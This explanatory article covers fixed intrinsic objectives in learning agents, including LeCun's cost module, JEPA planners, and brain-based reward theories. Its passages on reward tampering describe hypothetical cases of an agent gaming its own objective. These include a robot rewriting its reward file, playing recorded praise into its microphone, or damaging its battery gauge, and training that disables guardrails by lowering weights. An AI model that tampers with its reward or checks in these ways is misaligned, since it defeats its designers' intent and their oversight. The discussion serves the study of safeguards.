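# Fixed intrinsic objectives and built-in drives in artificial learning agents

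## What is a built-in objective, and how does it differ from a goal the agent learns?

A built-in objective is a measure of success that a designer writes into a learning agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or the control software of a chemical plant, and that the agent's learning does not change. The agent's behaviour changes with experience, and the objective determines which experiences count as good or bad. Hunger and pain play a similar role in animals. A rat feels pain from an electric shock without having to learn to, but it must learn which corridor leads to a shock.

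Most of the theory of such agents comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The basic idea is simple, but the terminology is confusing. Researchers use "intrinsic" in two senses and "fixed" in at least four, so a claim that is true in one sense can be false in another.

### The parts of a learning agent

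Imagine a household robot that clears tables, carries laundry and recharges at a dock in the hall. The designer's objective is a tidy house and contented owners. The designer cannot measure contentment, so they build in two drives. Each drive is one component of the signal and is tied to one need or tendency. The battery drive gives −1 on each time step when the charge gauge reads below 20 per cent, and 0 otherwise. The praise drive gives +1 whenever a speech classifier connected to the microphone detects words of praise.

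The robot is hypothetical, but engineers have built similar agents. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes artificial agents that monitor variables such as power level or temperature and convert the reduction of a need directly into reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* reports that researchers in that field have given much attention to rewarding a robot for keeping its internal needs satisfied.

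At each time step, the robot's situation, called its state, includes its position, its charge, who is in the room and what is on the table. The robot takes an action and then receives a reward, a single number that rates how good the present state is. Engineers often use a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed, so a low battery has a cost of 1 rather than a reward of −1. The robot's total reward is the weighted sum of its two drives, with both weights set to 1.

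The robot's policy is the learned rule that maps situations to actions. A good policy looks past the next reward and maximises a discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ is the reward on the step after that, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The future is uncertain, so the formal objective is the expected value of this sum (Belikov, 2026, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*).

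The discount factor γ can change which action is best even when the reward function stays the same. Suppose the robot has enough charge either to clear the table or to reach the dock before the gauge falls below 20 per cent, but not both. If it clears the table first, it earns praise on the first step and then spends three steps with a low battery. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum is 1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729, or about −1.44. If it charges first, it receives no reward for three steps and earns praise on the fourth, for a sum of 0.9³, or about 0.73, so charging first is better. With γ = 0.3, the two sums become 0.58 and 0.03, and the robot should clear the table first. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, therefore class the discount factor as a parameter of the agent, so two agents with the same built-in signal can behave differently because one gives less weight to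 later rewards.

The robot cannot read these sums off its sensors because they depend on future rewards. To predict them, it needs a critic, also called a value function, which is a learned part of the agent. Reward and value can differ sharply. A robot that has just reached its dock with 15 per cent charge still receives −1, but an accurate critic assigns the situation a high value because the penalties are about to end. Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what will follow from an action. For example, it might predict that going down the corridor leads to the dock, or that dropping a plate will bring someone into the room. Other agents have no world model and learn only from what actually happens to them.

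The word "critic" can have a different meaning in older papers. In Singh and colleagues' diagram of the standard set-up, the critic issues the rewards and belongs to the agent's environment. They warn against confusing it with the "adaptive critic", the learned predictor inside the agent, which is what "critic" on its own usually means today.

### Built-in rewards and learned goals

Suppose the owners come home at six and usually thank the robot in the hall. After some weeks the critic assigns a high value to being in the hall at six, and the policy takes the robot there. A visitor would call this one of the robot's goals, though nobody programmed it. The robot learned it because being in the hall at six predicts praise, and the goal would fade if the owners started coming in by the back door. The built-in reward of +1 for praise would stay the same however many evenings passed without any.

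Psychologists make the same distinction between primary and secondary reward. According to Singh and colleagues, the reward in a reinforcement learning system corresponds to primary reward, which in animals works through processes that evolution has hard-wired. The value function is the basis of secondary reward, because a learned prediction of reward comes to act as a reward itself. A secondary reinforcer loses its power over time unless the primary one regularly follows it.

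We can therefore roughly test whether a goal is built in or learned by removing whatever the goal predicts and seeing whether the agent keeps pursuing it. The test works only on an agent that is still learning. If we switch off the robot's learning, it will keep visiting the hall at six indefinitely, even though the visit was never part of its built-in objective.

Barto and colleagues hypothesise that a well-chosen primary reward function captures regularities that hold across the many environments an agent might face, while the value function captures those of the particular environment it is in. On this view, two robots from the same factory would still have the same drives after a month in different houses, but they would have learned different goals.

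### Two senses of "intrinsic"

In psychology, "intrinsic" describes a person's reason for doing an activity. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, call a person intrinsically motivated when they do something because it is satisfying in itself, and extrinsically motivated when they do it because it leads to some separable outcome. A student who does homework out of curiosity is intrinsically motivated, while one who does it to win the approval of a teacher or parent is extrinsically motivated.

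When machine learning researchers call a reward intrinsic, they are more often referring to where it comes from. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes intrinsic reward as part of the agent's learning algorithm and notes that psychologists use the term differently. It says designers either add this reward to the environment's reward as a bonus or use it alone. Belikov counts a reward as intrinsic if the agent can compute it solely from what it observes during its lifetime. A tidiness score that an inspector kept out of the robot's sight would not count.

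Both of the household robot's drives are intrinsic in the machine learning sense, since the robot computes them from its own gauge and microphone, but neither is intrinsic in the psychological sense. Praise is what Ryan and Deci's second student works for, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also lists a teacher's praise among extrinsic motives. The battery drive resembles hunger, which *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) classifies as internal but extrinsic, because the stimulus arises within the animal but the animal searches to get food. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) similarly ties extrinsic motivation to acquiring material resources. A drive to explore unfamiliar rooms would be intrinsic in both senses. Yann LeCun uses the machine learning sense when he calls the fixed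 signal in his proposed agent architecture an "intrinsic cost".

Researchers dispute whether there is a firm line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. Barto and colleagues reject the proposal that extrinsic signals come from outside the agent and intrinsic ones from inside it, because the brain generates all reward signals, generally from a mixture of internal and external information. A food reward depends on satiety as well as on the food, and a curiosity reward depends on the animal's ability to predict outside events as well as on the events themselves. Singh and colleagues conclude that no hard and fast computational feature separates the two kinds. In their view, they differ by degree, in how directly the rewarded behaviour bears on evolutionary success.

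Others do make a distinction. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, complained that roboticists had conceived of intrinsic motivation in an ad hoc way, and proposed a unified definition based on the theory of the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. Under a definition in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, whatever that information means. An unexpected noise could qualify, but the word "thanks" could not, because its interest comes entirely from its meaning.

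This dispute matters less for built-in objectives than one might expect, because it is not about whether a designer writes the objective or the agent learns it. Psychologists considered and largely rejected the idea that intrinsic motivation is a learned, secondary reward. Children explore very soon after birth, before experience could have taught them that exploring leads to food or comfort. Singh and colleagues therefore treat intrinsic rewards as primary ones, present from the start of the agent's life. Curiosity and hunger would both be built in, whichever of them is called "intrinsic". A safer general term is "fixed signal", meaning a reward or cost function that the designer sets and the agent's learning does not alter.

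### Four senses of "fixed"

At minimum, calling a reward function "fixed" means that the agent's learning does not train it. Learning updates the critic, the policy and any world model, but not the rule that turns gauge readings and sounds into reward. That rule may still be the product of earlier training. The robot's praise classifier, for example, could be a neural network that the manufacturer trained on recordings and then froze. A fixed rule can also produce changing rewards. Barto and colleagues point out that a reward function can take the agent's own memory or prediction errors as inputs. With a curiosity reward of this type, the reward for entering a given room falls once the agent has learned what is in it, even though the formula stays the same.

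An untrained reward function may still be editable. The household robot's reward function is a file, and if the robot can write to the disk that holds it, it can replace the +1 for praise with +1 for everything. Storing the file in read-only memory would prevent this. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates this kind of editing with a small grid world in which the agent earns reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area and loses reward for pushing rocks there. One tile gives access to a parameter of the reward function, so the function in effect can differ from the one the designer intended.

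Protecting the reward code would not protect its inputs. The robot could play a recording of an owner's thanks into its own microphone, or damage the gauge so that it always reads full, without changing the code. For this reason, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs as separate problems. Input tampering changes the relationship between the features of the world that matter to the task and the readings that reach the reward function. Inputs are also harder to check than code. A designer can feed the reward function any reading and check the output, but testing whether readings match the world requires creating the actual states of the world. The paper adds that an agent can game a reward function without tampering with its inputs. For example, a robot could interrupt dinner to fish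 for compliments and receive real praise through a working microphone.

Finally, "fixed" may refer to the weights on the components. Weighted sums are common. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes combining an intrinsic and an extrinsic reward using a coefficient between 0 and 1. Changing the weights can reverse a decision even if each drive still measures the same thing. Suppose the weight on the battery drive is cut from 1 to 0.1 for the robot choosing between the table and the dock, with γ = 0.9. Clearing the table first is now worth 1 − 0.24, or 0.76, and charging first is still worth 0.73, so the robot now clears the table first. An owner could make such a change in a settings menu, and so could a software update. A designer could also write a rule that raises the battery weight as the charge falls. The whole function, including the rule, would then be fixed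 in the minimal sense even if the weights changed every minute.

None of the four properties guarantees another. The first is easy to achieve, because a designer only has to leave the reward function out of the learning updates. Protecting the inputs is probably the hardest, because the microphone has to stay open to outside sound to pick up praise.

### Signals used in training and signals used in action

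A further distinction concerns when the signal operates. In most language models that developers train by reinforcement, the reward exists only during training. The model produces an answer; a scoring program, often a second network trained on human judgements or an automatic check of the result, rates it; and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that highly rated answers become more likely. After release the parameters usually stay as they are, and nothing in the system computes a reward while the model answers a user. Only the policy remains. (A developer can bring the scorer back, for instance to choose the best of several drafts, and the resulting system does then consult a signal as it acts.)

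Other agents compute their signal for as long as they operate. Some use it to plan. Their world model generates possible courses of action, and the agent picks the one with the best predicted total. Others use it to keep learning, as Barto and colleagues' simulated agents do when they adjust their estimates after every step. Many designs do both.

The difference shows up if someone changes the signal. Suppose an engineer cuts the battery weight to 0.1 in three robots. The robot whose learning ended at the factory never changes its behavior in response, because its policy no longer depends on the reward function. The robot that plans directly with the signal may choose differently at its first decision after the change. The robot that learns through a critic behaves as before at first, then changes gradually as the critic learns to predict the new rewards.

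The four senses of "fixed" therefore matter to different degrees in the two kinds of system. If a model received reward only in training, editing the reward code after release changes nothing, although a fault in that code during training may have permanently shaped the policy. The household robot, by contrast, computes both drives on every step in the owners' house and learns from the result, so a recording played into its microphone in its tenth year of service would still alter what it does.

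## How does a learned critic turn a fixed signal into behaviour?

The household robot's two drives depend only on the present moment. A gauge at 25 per cent produces no cost, even when the robot is about to carry a heavy load of laundry away from the dock. To turn back early enough, the robot has to act on its critic's forecast of future costs.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed an agent built around this idea. He called the work a position paper and credited almost all of its ideas to earlier authors. It reports no experiments, but it is a good worked example because the fixed and learned parts of the agent's objective are separate modules joined by short equations.

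### The cost module

LeCun's agent has six modules. Perception estimates the state of the world from the sensors, the world model predicts future states, and the actor proposes actions. The cost module rates states, and a short-term memory stores states with their costs. A configurator adjusts the other modules for the current task.

The cost module's output is a single number, which LeCun calls "energy" and describes as the agent's level of discomfort. The agent acts so as to keep this number low on average. For a state s, the total cost is

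C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

where

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

IC, the intrinsic cost, is the fixed signal, and each of its terms is one drive. TC is the trainable cost, which LeCun also calls the critic. The configurator sets the weights u and v.

LeCun suggests cost terms for a robot that correspond to pain and hunger, such as excessive force on the body, dangerous heat and low energy reserves. He also suggests social terms that would make human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds a term for violating hard-coded behavioural constraints. The household robot has only two terms, a positive cost for a low battery and a negative cost for praise.

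A designer could instead program the behaviour directly, or train the robot to copy an expert. LeCun argues that defining an objective takes less engineering than programming a behaviour and works better when something unexpected happens. For example, a rule that sends the robot down the corridor when its charge is low fails if someone shuts the door, whereas a robot that minimises battery cost can look for a way through the kitchen.

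Some of the trainable terms forecast future intrinsic cost, as a critic usually does. Others measure progress on a subgoal that the configurator has chosen; LeCun's example is whether a nut is on its screw. A subgoal term need not forecast intrinsic cost, so its connection to the fixed signal depends on the configurator choosing subgoals that reduce that cost.

### Planning, and acting without a plan

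LeCun's agent can act in two ways. The slower one, which he calls Mode-2, plans with the world model:

1. Perception estimates the current state, and the cost module computes its cost.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as clearing the table and then walking to the dock.
3. The world model predicts the state that will follow each action.
4. The cost module rates each predicted state and adds up the results: F = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T).
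5. The actor changes the sequence to reduce F, and the agent repeats the simulation and the rating until it finds a sequence with a low cost.
6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, and then plans afresh from what it observes.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs, so that the critic can learn from them later.

The search in step 5 can use gradients. LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in each action would change F, then adjust all the actions at once in the direction that lowers F. Gradients help less with a choice between separate options, such as the table or the dock, so LeCun proposes search methods such as dynamic programming for those. Control engineers call the whole loop model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, unlike the classical one, the agent learns the world model and part of the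 cost.

Planning in this way needs a cost that the agent can compute for imagined states. In most reinforcement learning, as LeCun points out, the environment issues the reward, and the agent has to try an action to find out its reward. The intrinsic cost is a function inside the agent, so if the world model can predict a flat battery, the robot can compute the cost of that state even if its battery has never run flat.

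The faster way, Mode-1, uses a policy, a = A(s), without the world model or the cost. The cost module still records the state's cost for later training. LeCun's agent has only one world model, so it can plan only one complex task at a time, but it can run several policies at once.

The policies learn from the plans. When planning produces a low-cost sequence of actions, training adjusts the policy to reduce the difference between each planned action and the one the policy would have chosen in the same state. After planning its way to the dock many times, the robot heads there without planning when its charge is low. The planner can also start from the policy's output, which reduces the searching it has to do.

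Changing the weight on a drive changes the planner's behaviour immediately, but the policy behaves as before until it is retrained on new plans.

### Training the critic from memory

The critic learns from the agent's memory, where the intrinsic cost module stores triplets of time, state and intrinsic cost: (τ, s_τ, IC(s_τ)). To make a training example, the critic retrieves the state at one time and the intrinsic cost at a later time, τ + δ. Training then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error

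(IC(s_τ₊δ) − TC(s_τ))²

Suppose the robot is folding laundry at two o'clock with its gauge at 22 per cent. Ten minutes later the gauge reads 18 per cent and the intrinsic cost is 1. The critic learns to predict a cost of 1 from the two o'clock state. Minimising squared error moves the prediction towards the average outcome, so if the robot reaches the dock in time on half of such afternoons, the prediction settles near 0.5.

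The triplets can include states that the world model only predicted during planning. A robot with an accurate world model could therefore learn to avoid a flat battery without ever having one. If the model were inaccurate, the critic would learn from events that could never happen.

This simple version predicts the cost at only one delay, so with δ set to ten minutes, the critic misses a cost that begins after three minutes and ends after eight. LeCun says more complex schemes could predict the discounted sum of future costs. He compares his method with the critic training in A2C, a standard algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together.

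### Temporal-difference learning

The general method for learning such a sum is temporal-difference learning. Let V(s) be the critic's estimate of the discounted cost to come, counted from the next step on. If the estimates are correct, then on average the value of a state equals the cost on the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The agent can check this after every step. It compares the two sides and moves its estimate part of the way towards agreement:

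V(s) ← V(s) + α[c + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here c is the cost on the step just taken, s′ is the new state, γ is the discount factor and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, which neuroscientists have compared with dopamine signals. A positive error means that costs are turning out higher than the critic predicted.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains the purpose of such learning with a board game. A player learns whether a move was good only when the game ends, and must then use the result to go back through the earlier moves and correct the values that were too high or too low.

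In a simple numerical example, the household robot now has only two penalties, 10 for an empty battery and 1 for walking to the dock. The discount is 0.9 per step, and penalties stop accumulating when the robot docks or its battery runs out. The robot is clearing the table and has just enough charge to reach the dock if it leaves now. If it keeps working, its battery will be empty in two steps.

Working on: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

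Docking: 1

The robot docks, although its present cost is 0 and docking is the only choice with a nonzero cost on the next step. If it minimised only the next step's cost, it would carry on clearing the table.

These values apply to courses of action, so the critic's input has to include what the robot is doing as well as where it is. LeCun allows for this, since the stored states can include information about actions. Suppose the critic's estimates for continuing to work all start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the robot keeps working until its battery is empty. Each time this happens, the update rule changes the estimates as follows.

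| Times the battery has run out | Estimate with two steps left | Estimate with one step left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| Limit | 9 | 10 |

The first flat battery changes only the estimate for the step just before it. The second raises the estimate for the earlier step to 2.25. That is well below 9 but more than the penalty for docking, so a robot that picks the option with the lower estimated penalty will dock from then on.

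Once the robot starts docking, its estimate may stop improving, because it no longer runs out of charge and so collects no more evidence about what happens when it does. Suppose the owners move the dock upstairs and the penalty for the walk rises to 3. The robot should still dock, since 3 is less than 9, but it compares 3 with its estimate of 2.25 and keeps working. It could avoid this mistake by occasionally testing the option it thinks is worse, or by learning from imagined runs.

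Other training rules carry a cost back faster. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes an agent with a world model, an actor and a critic that learns from simulated sequences 15 steps long. The critic's training target mixes one-step predictions with longer sums, in proportions set by a parameter λ (lambda). Setting λ to 0 gives the target in the update rule above, and setting it to 1 gives the full sum of costs along the sequence. The agent uses λ = 0.95, which would raise the household robot's estimate at two steps from 0 to about 4.3 after the first flat battery.

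A critic also reduces the planner's computation. If the robot simulated only one step ahead with its world model, it would predict no cost for continuing to work. Adding the critic's value for the state reached, discounted by 0.9, raises the predicted cost to 9 without further simulation. LeCun says one of the critic's two roles is to anticipate long-term outcomes with little use of the computationally demanding world model.

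LeCun's planning equation counts the same cost more than once if the critic predicts the whole sum of future costs. The equation adds C(s), which includes the critic's forecast, at every predicted state. If the robot keeps working, the next state has an intrinsic cost of 0 and a forecast of 10, and the state after that has an intrinsic cost of 10 and a forecast of 0. The total is 20, although the battery goes flat only once. A cost further in the future would appear in more forecasts, so the plan would count it more times. The usual solution is to add the critic's forecast only at the last predicted state. LeCun's design allows this, since he says only that the total is "generally" a sum over time steps.

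As a side effect, discounting would make the robot put off the walk to the dock until the last safe moment. If it had enough charge to work for one more step and still reach the dock, doing so would carry a penalty of 0.9 × 1, or 0.9, which is less than the penalty for docking at once. A designer who wants the robot to leave earlier has to add an incentive, such as a penalty that rises as the charge falls.

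### What is immutable and what is not

LeCun says that the intrinsic cost must be closed to both learning and outside modification to prevent "behavioral collapse" or "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He does not spell out what collapse would involve, but one form could occur if training were able to reduce the intrinsic cost by altering the function itself. The simplest solution would be a function that outputs zero for every state, which would leave the robot no reason to prefer the dock to the table. It is less clear whether immutability also prevents drift.

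The configurator can change every weight u while the agent runs. Lowering the weight on the battery drive can reverse the choice between the table and the dock, as it did in the earlier example, and a weight of zero would remove the drive.

LeCun recommends that the configurator adjust the intrinsic cost only by reweighting its terms, because more complex changes could make the basic drives, including any safety guardrails, hard to control. He would allow much more flexible changes to the critic. But reweighting alone can disable a guardrail, because the equations set no minimum weight. A designer could fix the weights on the safety terms and let the configurator change only the others.

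LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it could learn to divide a task into subgoals. Training it to reduce the total cost would be risky if it also controlled the weights in that total, because it could reduce the cost by lowering the weights. One alternative would be to judge it by a separate copy of the intrinsic cost with fixed weights.

Reweighting also makes some of the critic's training data out of date, because each triplet stores the intrinsic cost as a single number computed with the weights used at the time. A critic that learns from old triplets therefore predicts the intrinsic cost under the old weights. If the memory stored each drive's contribution separately, the agent could recompute the total with the new weights.

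The intrinsic cost also depends on learned inputs. It receives a description of the state from perception or the world model, not a direct reading of the battery gauge, and training can change both modules. If retraining alters how perception represents a low charge, the same battery formula can produce a different cost. LeCun also allows gradients of the cost to pass back into perception for learning. Without some safeguard, training could then lower the cost by making perception represent the battery as fuller than it is.

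### Objective-driven AI in 2025 and 2026

LeCun has promoted this approach as "objective-driven AI", a name he used in slides for a talk at Harvard (LeCun, 2024). There he called for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Steven Byrnes challenges this claim in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. In a later talk in Paris (transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*), LeCun again asked for systems that plan their actions to fulfil an objective. By then he called the programme Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI. He announced in late 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and Fortune (2025) reported that he said his new company would continue the programme.

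Since then LeCun has talked much more about world models than about built-in costs. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), a statement from the new company, describes models that learn abstract representations of sensor data and ignore unpredictable details. In his interview with Manyika, LeCun describes planning as a search for actions that lead to a target state that the user specifies, and curiosity as trying actions whose outcomes the agent cannot reliably predict. He does not mention an intrinsic cost or use the phrase "objective-driven AI". Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026) reports that at Sciences Po in September 2026 he again presented world models as the way forward.

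The systems that LeCun and his colleagues have published show the same emphasis. They use a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a type of world model that predicts a compressed representation of the next observation instead of every pixel. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, stacked several such models so that the higher levels predict further ahead. The top level plans towards a goal image, and its predictions become subgoals for the level below. Using three levels raised a simulated four-legged robot's success rate at crossing a maze from 18 to 73 per cent. The paper also used video from real robots, but tested the planning offline.

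This agent resembles LeCun's 2022 planner but has a much simpler cost. Zhang and colleagues trained the models without any reward, and the top-level planner minimises the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal:

‖predicted state − goal state‖²

The cost formula stays the same from task to task, but someone has to supply the goal each time. Without a goal image the cost is undefined, whereas a battery drive gives the household robot a reason to act even when nobody has asked for anything. *VJEPA* (2026) similarly describes other planners built on JEPA models as searching for actions that minimise a goal-dependent cost.

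In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), a group that also included LeCun, came closer to a critic. The underlying cost is 1 for each step at which the agent has not reached its goal. They trained the representation so that the distance between two states approximates the discounted cost of getting from one to the other, using a loss that contains the temporal-difference error. The planner minimises this learned distance.

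Of several versions tested on simple navigation tasks, the best used a quasi-distance, a measure that can differ between the outward and return journeys. Compared with a standard JEPA planner, it raised the success rate from 0.55 to 0.71 and from 0.89 to 0.96 in two versions of a task with a wall and a door, and from 0.54 to 0.63 in mazes. So a learned forecast of a fixed cost helped planning in these small environments. Simultaneously training the representation to predict future states made the results worse.

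The learned values were less reliable for distant goals, which Destrade and colleagues attribute partly to discounting. With a discount of 0.9, for example, moving from two steps away to one reduces the future cost by 0.9, but moving from 41 steps away to 40 reduces it by only about 0.015, so a small error in the critic can hide the difference. They suggest that a hierarchy of representations, with higher levels covering longer distances, might help.

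More planning does not necessarily produce better behaviour, even with a fixed objective. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CriticJEPA* with a frozen H-JEPA model in the simulated maze. They reset the simulator to the same state before each test, carried out the planned actions, and compared the predicted distance to the subgoal with the real distance. During the first 10 rounds of gradient improvement, the average real distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 rounds it was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling. The gap between the two had grown from 8.6 to 16.7.

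Liu and colleagues explain this by writing the predicted cost as the true cost minus the model's optimism. A plan can therefore lower its predicted cost either by getting closer to the goal or by moving to actions for which the model is more optimistic. The household robot's planner could likewise choose a long detour because the world model wrongly predicts that the battery will last, even though the battery cost is correct for the predicted state.

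Their solution was to search less. A separate network proposed plans like those in recorded data, and the world model chose among them. The "critic" in the paper's title is this frozen world model, not a value function. Picking the best of 100 proposals, without gradient improvement, gave a real error of 20.2, lower than the gradient planner achieved at any stage tested. The search procedure also affects success on whole tasks. Three runs of the original planner, with the same model and the same 50 tasks but different random starting plans, solved 68, 80 and 68 per cent of the tasks, and at least one run solved 92 per cent of them.

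Other research groups have built agents with more explicit costs. The agent in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* combines a world model with a critic that learns from intrinsic rewards. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes planners that keep safety costs separate from reward and limit the expected safety cost to a budget. In LeCun's weighted sum, by contrast, a large enough gain on one drive can outweigh a loss on another. If carrying a knife past a child costs 5, six words of praise would make it worthwhile, whereas a safety budget of zero would rule it out regardless of the praise. According to the survey, though, the safety claims for such planners depend on learned costs and on the accuracy of the world model.

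No published system appears to have LeCun's full cost module, which combines immutable drives, a critic that learns to forecast them and a configurator that adjusts their weights. Separate systems have tested some of these parts, but their results don't show how the parts would behave together, and the configurator remains the least developed. LeCun's company could be working on a full system privately. In September 2026 its co-founder Michael Rabbat, who also worked on H-JEPA, said that it was still researching and building, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. The company has announced no product plans or timetable.

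## What do animal brains show about fixed drives and learned wants?

Animal brains may contain something close to LeCun's full cost module, with hunger, thirst and pain among the built-in drives. Because these drives evolved and were not programmed, researchers have to infer them from anatomy, neural recordings and behaviour.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

In his series of posts *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, revised in January 2026, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, describes the brain as a learning agent with a built-in reward function. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a machine as broadly capable as a person.) The third post, *Two subsystems* (2026), divides the brain by whether a part "learns from scratch". Such a part starts life with random connections and useless outputs, and becomes useful only through the animal's own experience.

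Byrnes assigns more than 90 per cent of the human brain's volume to what he calls the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem, whose rules come largely from the genome. When the body is short of food, for example, one set of rules produces a sensation of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, lowers fertility and dulls pain.

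Some innate rules work without learning. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, often a diving bird, and triggers flight. A mouse that had to learn to flee by trial and error might not survive the first attack. Other rules send reward to the learning subsystem. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to seek status because their brainstems reward different things, although their learning algorithms are similar.

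The mouse's escape circuit also illustrates a limit on what the genome can specify. The visual cortex may well learn to recognise expanding dark shapes, but the genome cannot specify in advance which cortical neurons will do so, so it cannot connect them to the escape circuit. Byrnes thinks this is why the brain has a second visual system, the superior colliculus in the brainstem. The same limit applies to everything else a person learns about, so the steering subsystem has no built-in access to concepts such as debt, popularity or soy sauce.

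### How a prediction comes to judge a plan

People nevertheless have strong feelings about such things. An essay on Byrnes's theory in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague. The steering subsystem would have to produce the bad feeling, but it contains nothing that represents a colleague or admiration.

Byrnes proposes a set of learned circuits called Thought Assessors, probably located mainly in the striatum and related regions. Each one receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict a single steering signal, such as the one for goosebumps or crying. When the actual signal arrives, it corrects the prediction. Connections from neurons that helped predict it survive, and the others weaken. One assessor predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, which Byrnes calls its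 valence. There may be hundreds or thousands of others.

The brain can then use these predictions to evaluate plans, because thinking about something activates some of the same neurons as experiencing it. For example, when a child eats cake and the steering subsystem responds to the sugar, the assessors learn to predict that response from the neurons that represent cake. Later, the thought of walking to the bakery brings cake to mind, the assessors predict the response again, and the plan feels attractive. A plan to walk to the post office doesn't produce this prediction, so it is less attractive. The child has learned the goal of buying cake, which genes don't specify.

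LeCun's planner also applies a learned forecast to imagined futures. Byrnes's model differs in having many critics, or assessors, whose predictions feed back into the reward. The *Asterisk* essay explains that the steering subsystem computes rewards partly from these predictions, so its rule can stay fixed while the triggers change. A baby laughs at peekaboo because an innate circuit responds to slight danger in a safe setting. On this theory, an adult laughs at a joke because assessors have learned to recognise a more abstract version of the same combination.

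The essay describes the theory as "far from validated in its details" but cites several findings in its favour. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if those regions held many special-purpose rules. But those regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which might require many cell types even if the regions don't teach the cortex. Songbirds provide more specific evidence. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, then practises, and its dopamine neurons respond according to how closely each note matches the memory. When it sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. So a bird's reward can depend on what it has learned and on the social situation.

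### What dopamine neurons signal

A brain that learns to predict reward needs a measure of how wrong its last prediction was. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, argued that dopamine neurons in the midbrain provide this measure. Their main evidence was recordings that Schultz and his co-workers made of single neurons in alert monkeys.

The neurons fired a short burst when a monkey touched a morsel of apple or received a drop of fruit juice. Between 55 and 80 per cent of them responded, and they responded alike to both rewards. A puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not have this effect. In one task, the monkey received juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it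 saw the light, and the neurons fired at the light and no longer at the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its resting rate exactly when the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

This pattern matches the temporal-difference error that the household robot's critic used, with reward r in place of cost:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

To see why, let the juice be worth 1 and set the discount factor γ to 1, so that delay makes no difference.

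| Event | Reward received | Predicted value before | Predicted value after | Error δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Light after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Expected juice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected juice fails to come | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The dopamine neurons fire at the light, stop firing at juice the monkey expects, and fall silent when that juice fails to appear. If they only detected juice, they would fire at every drop, and if they only responded to promising cues, they would not fall silent when the juice was missing. Their firing also depends on timing. When Hollerman and Schultz delivered the juice half a second earlier or later than the monkey expected, the bursts at the juice returned.

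Schultz and colleagues pointed out several gaps in their account. Dopamine neurons also fire at new stimuli for the first few presentations, and at neutral stimuli that look like rewarding ones. They carry little information about unpleasant events. A single error signal leaves out what kind of reward was better than expected, so an animal guided by this signal alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. Fruit flies seem to have a more specialised arrangement, with about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of their learning centre.

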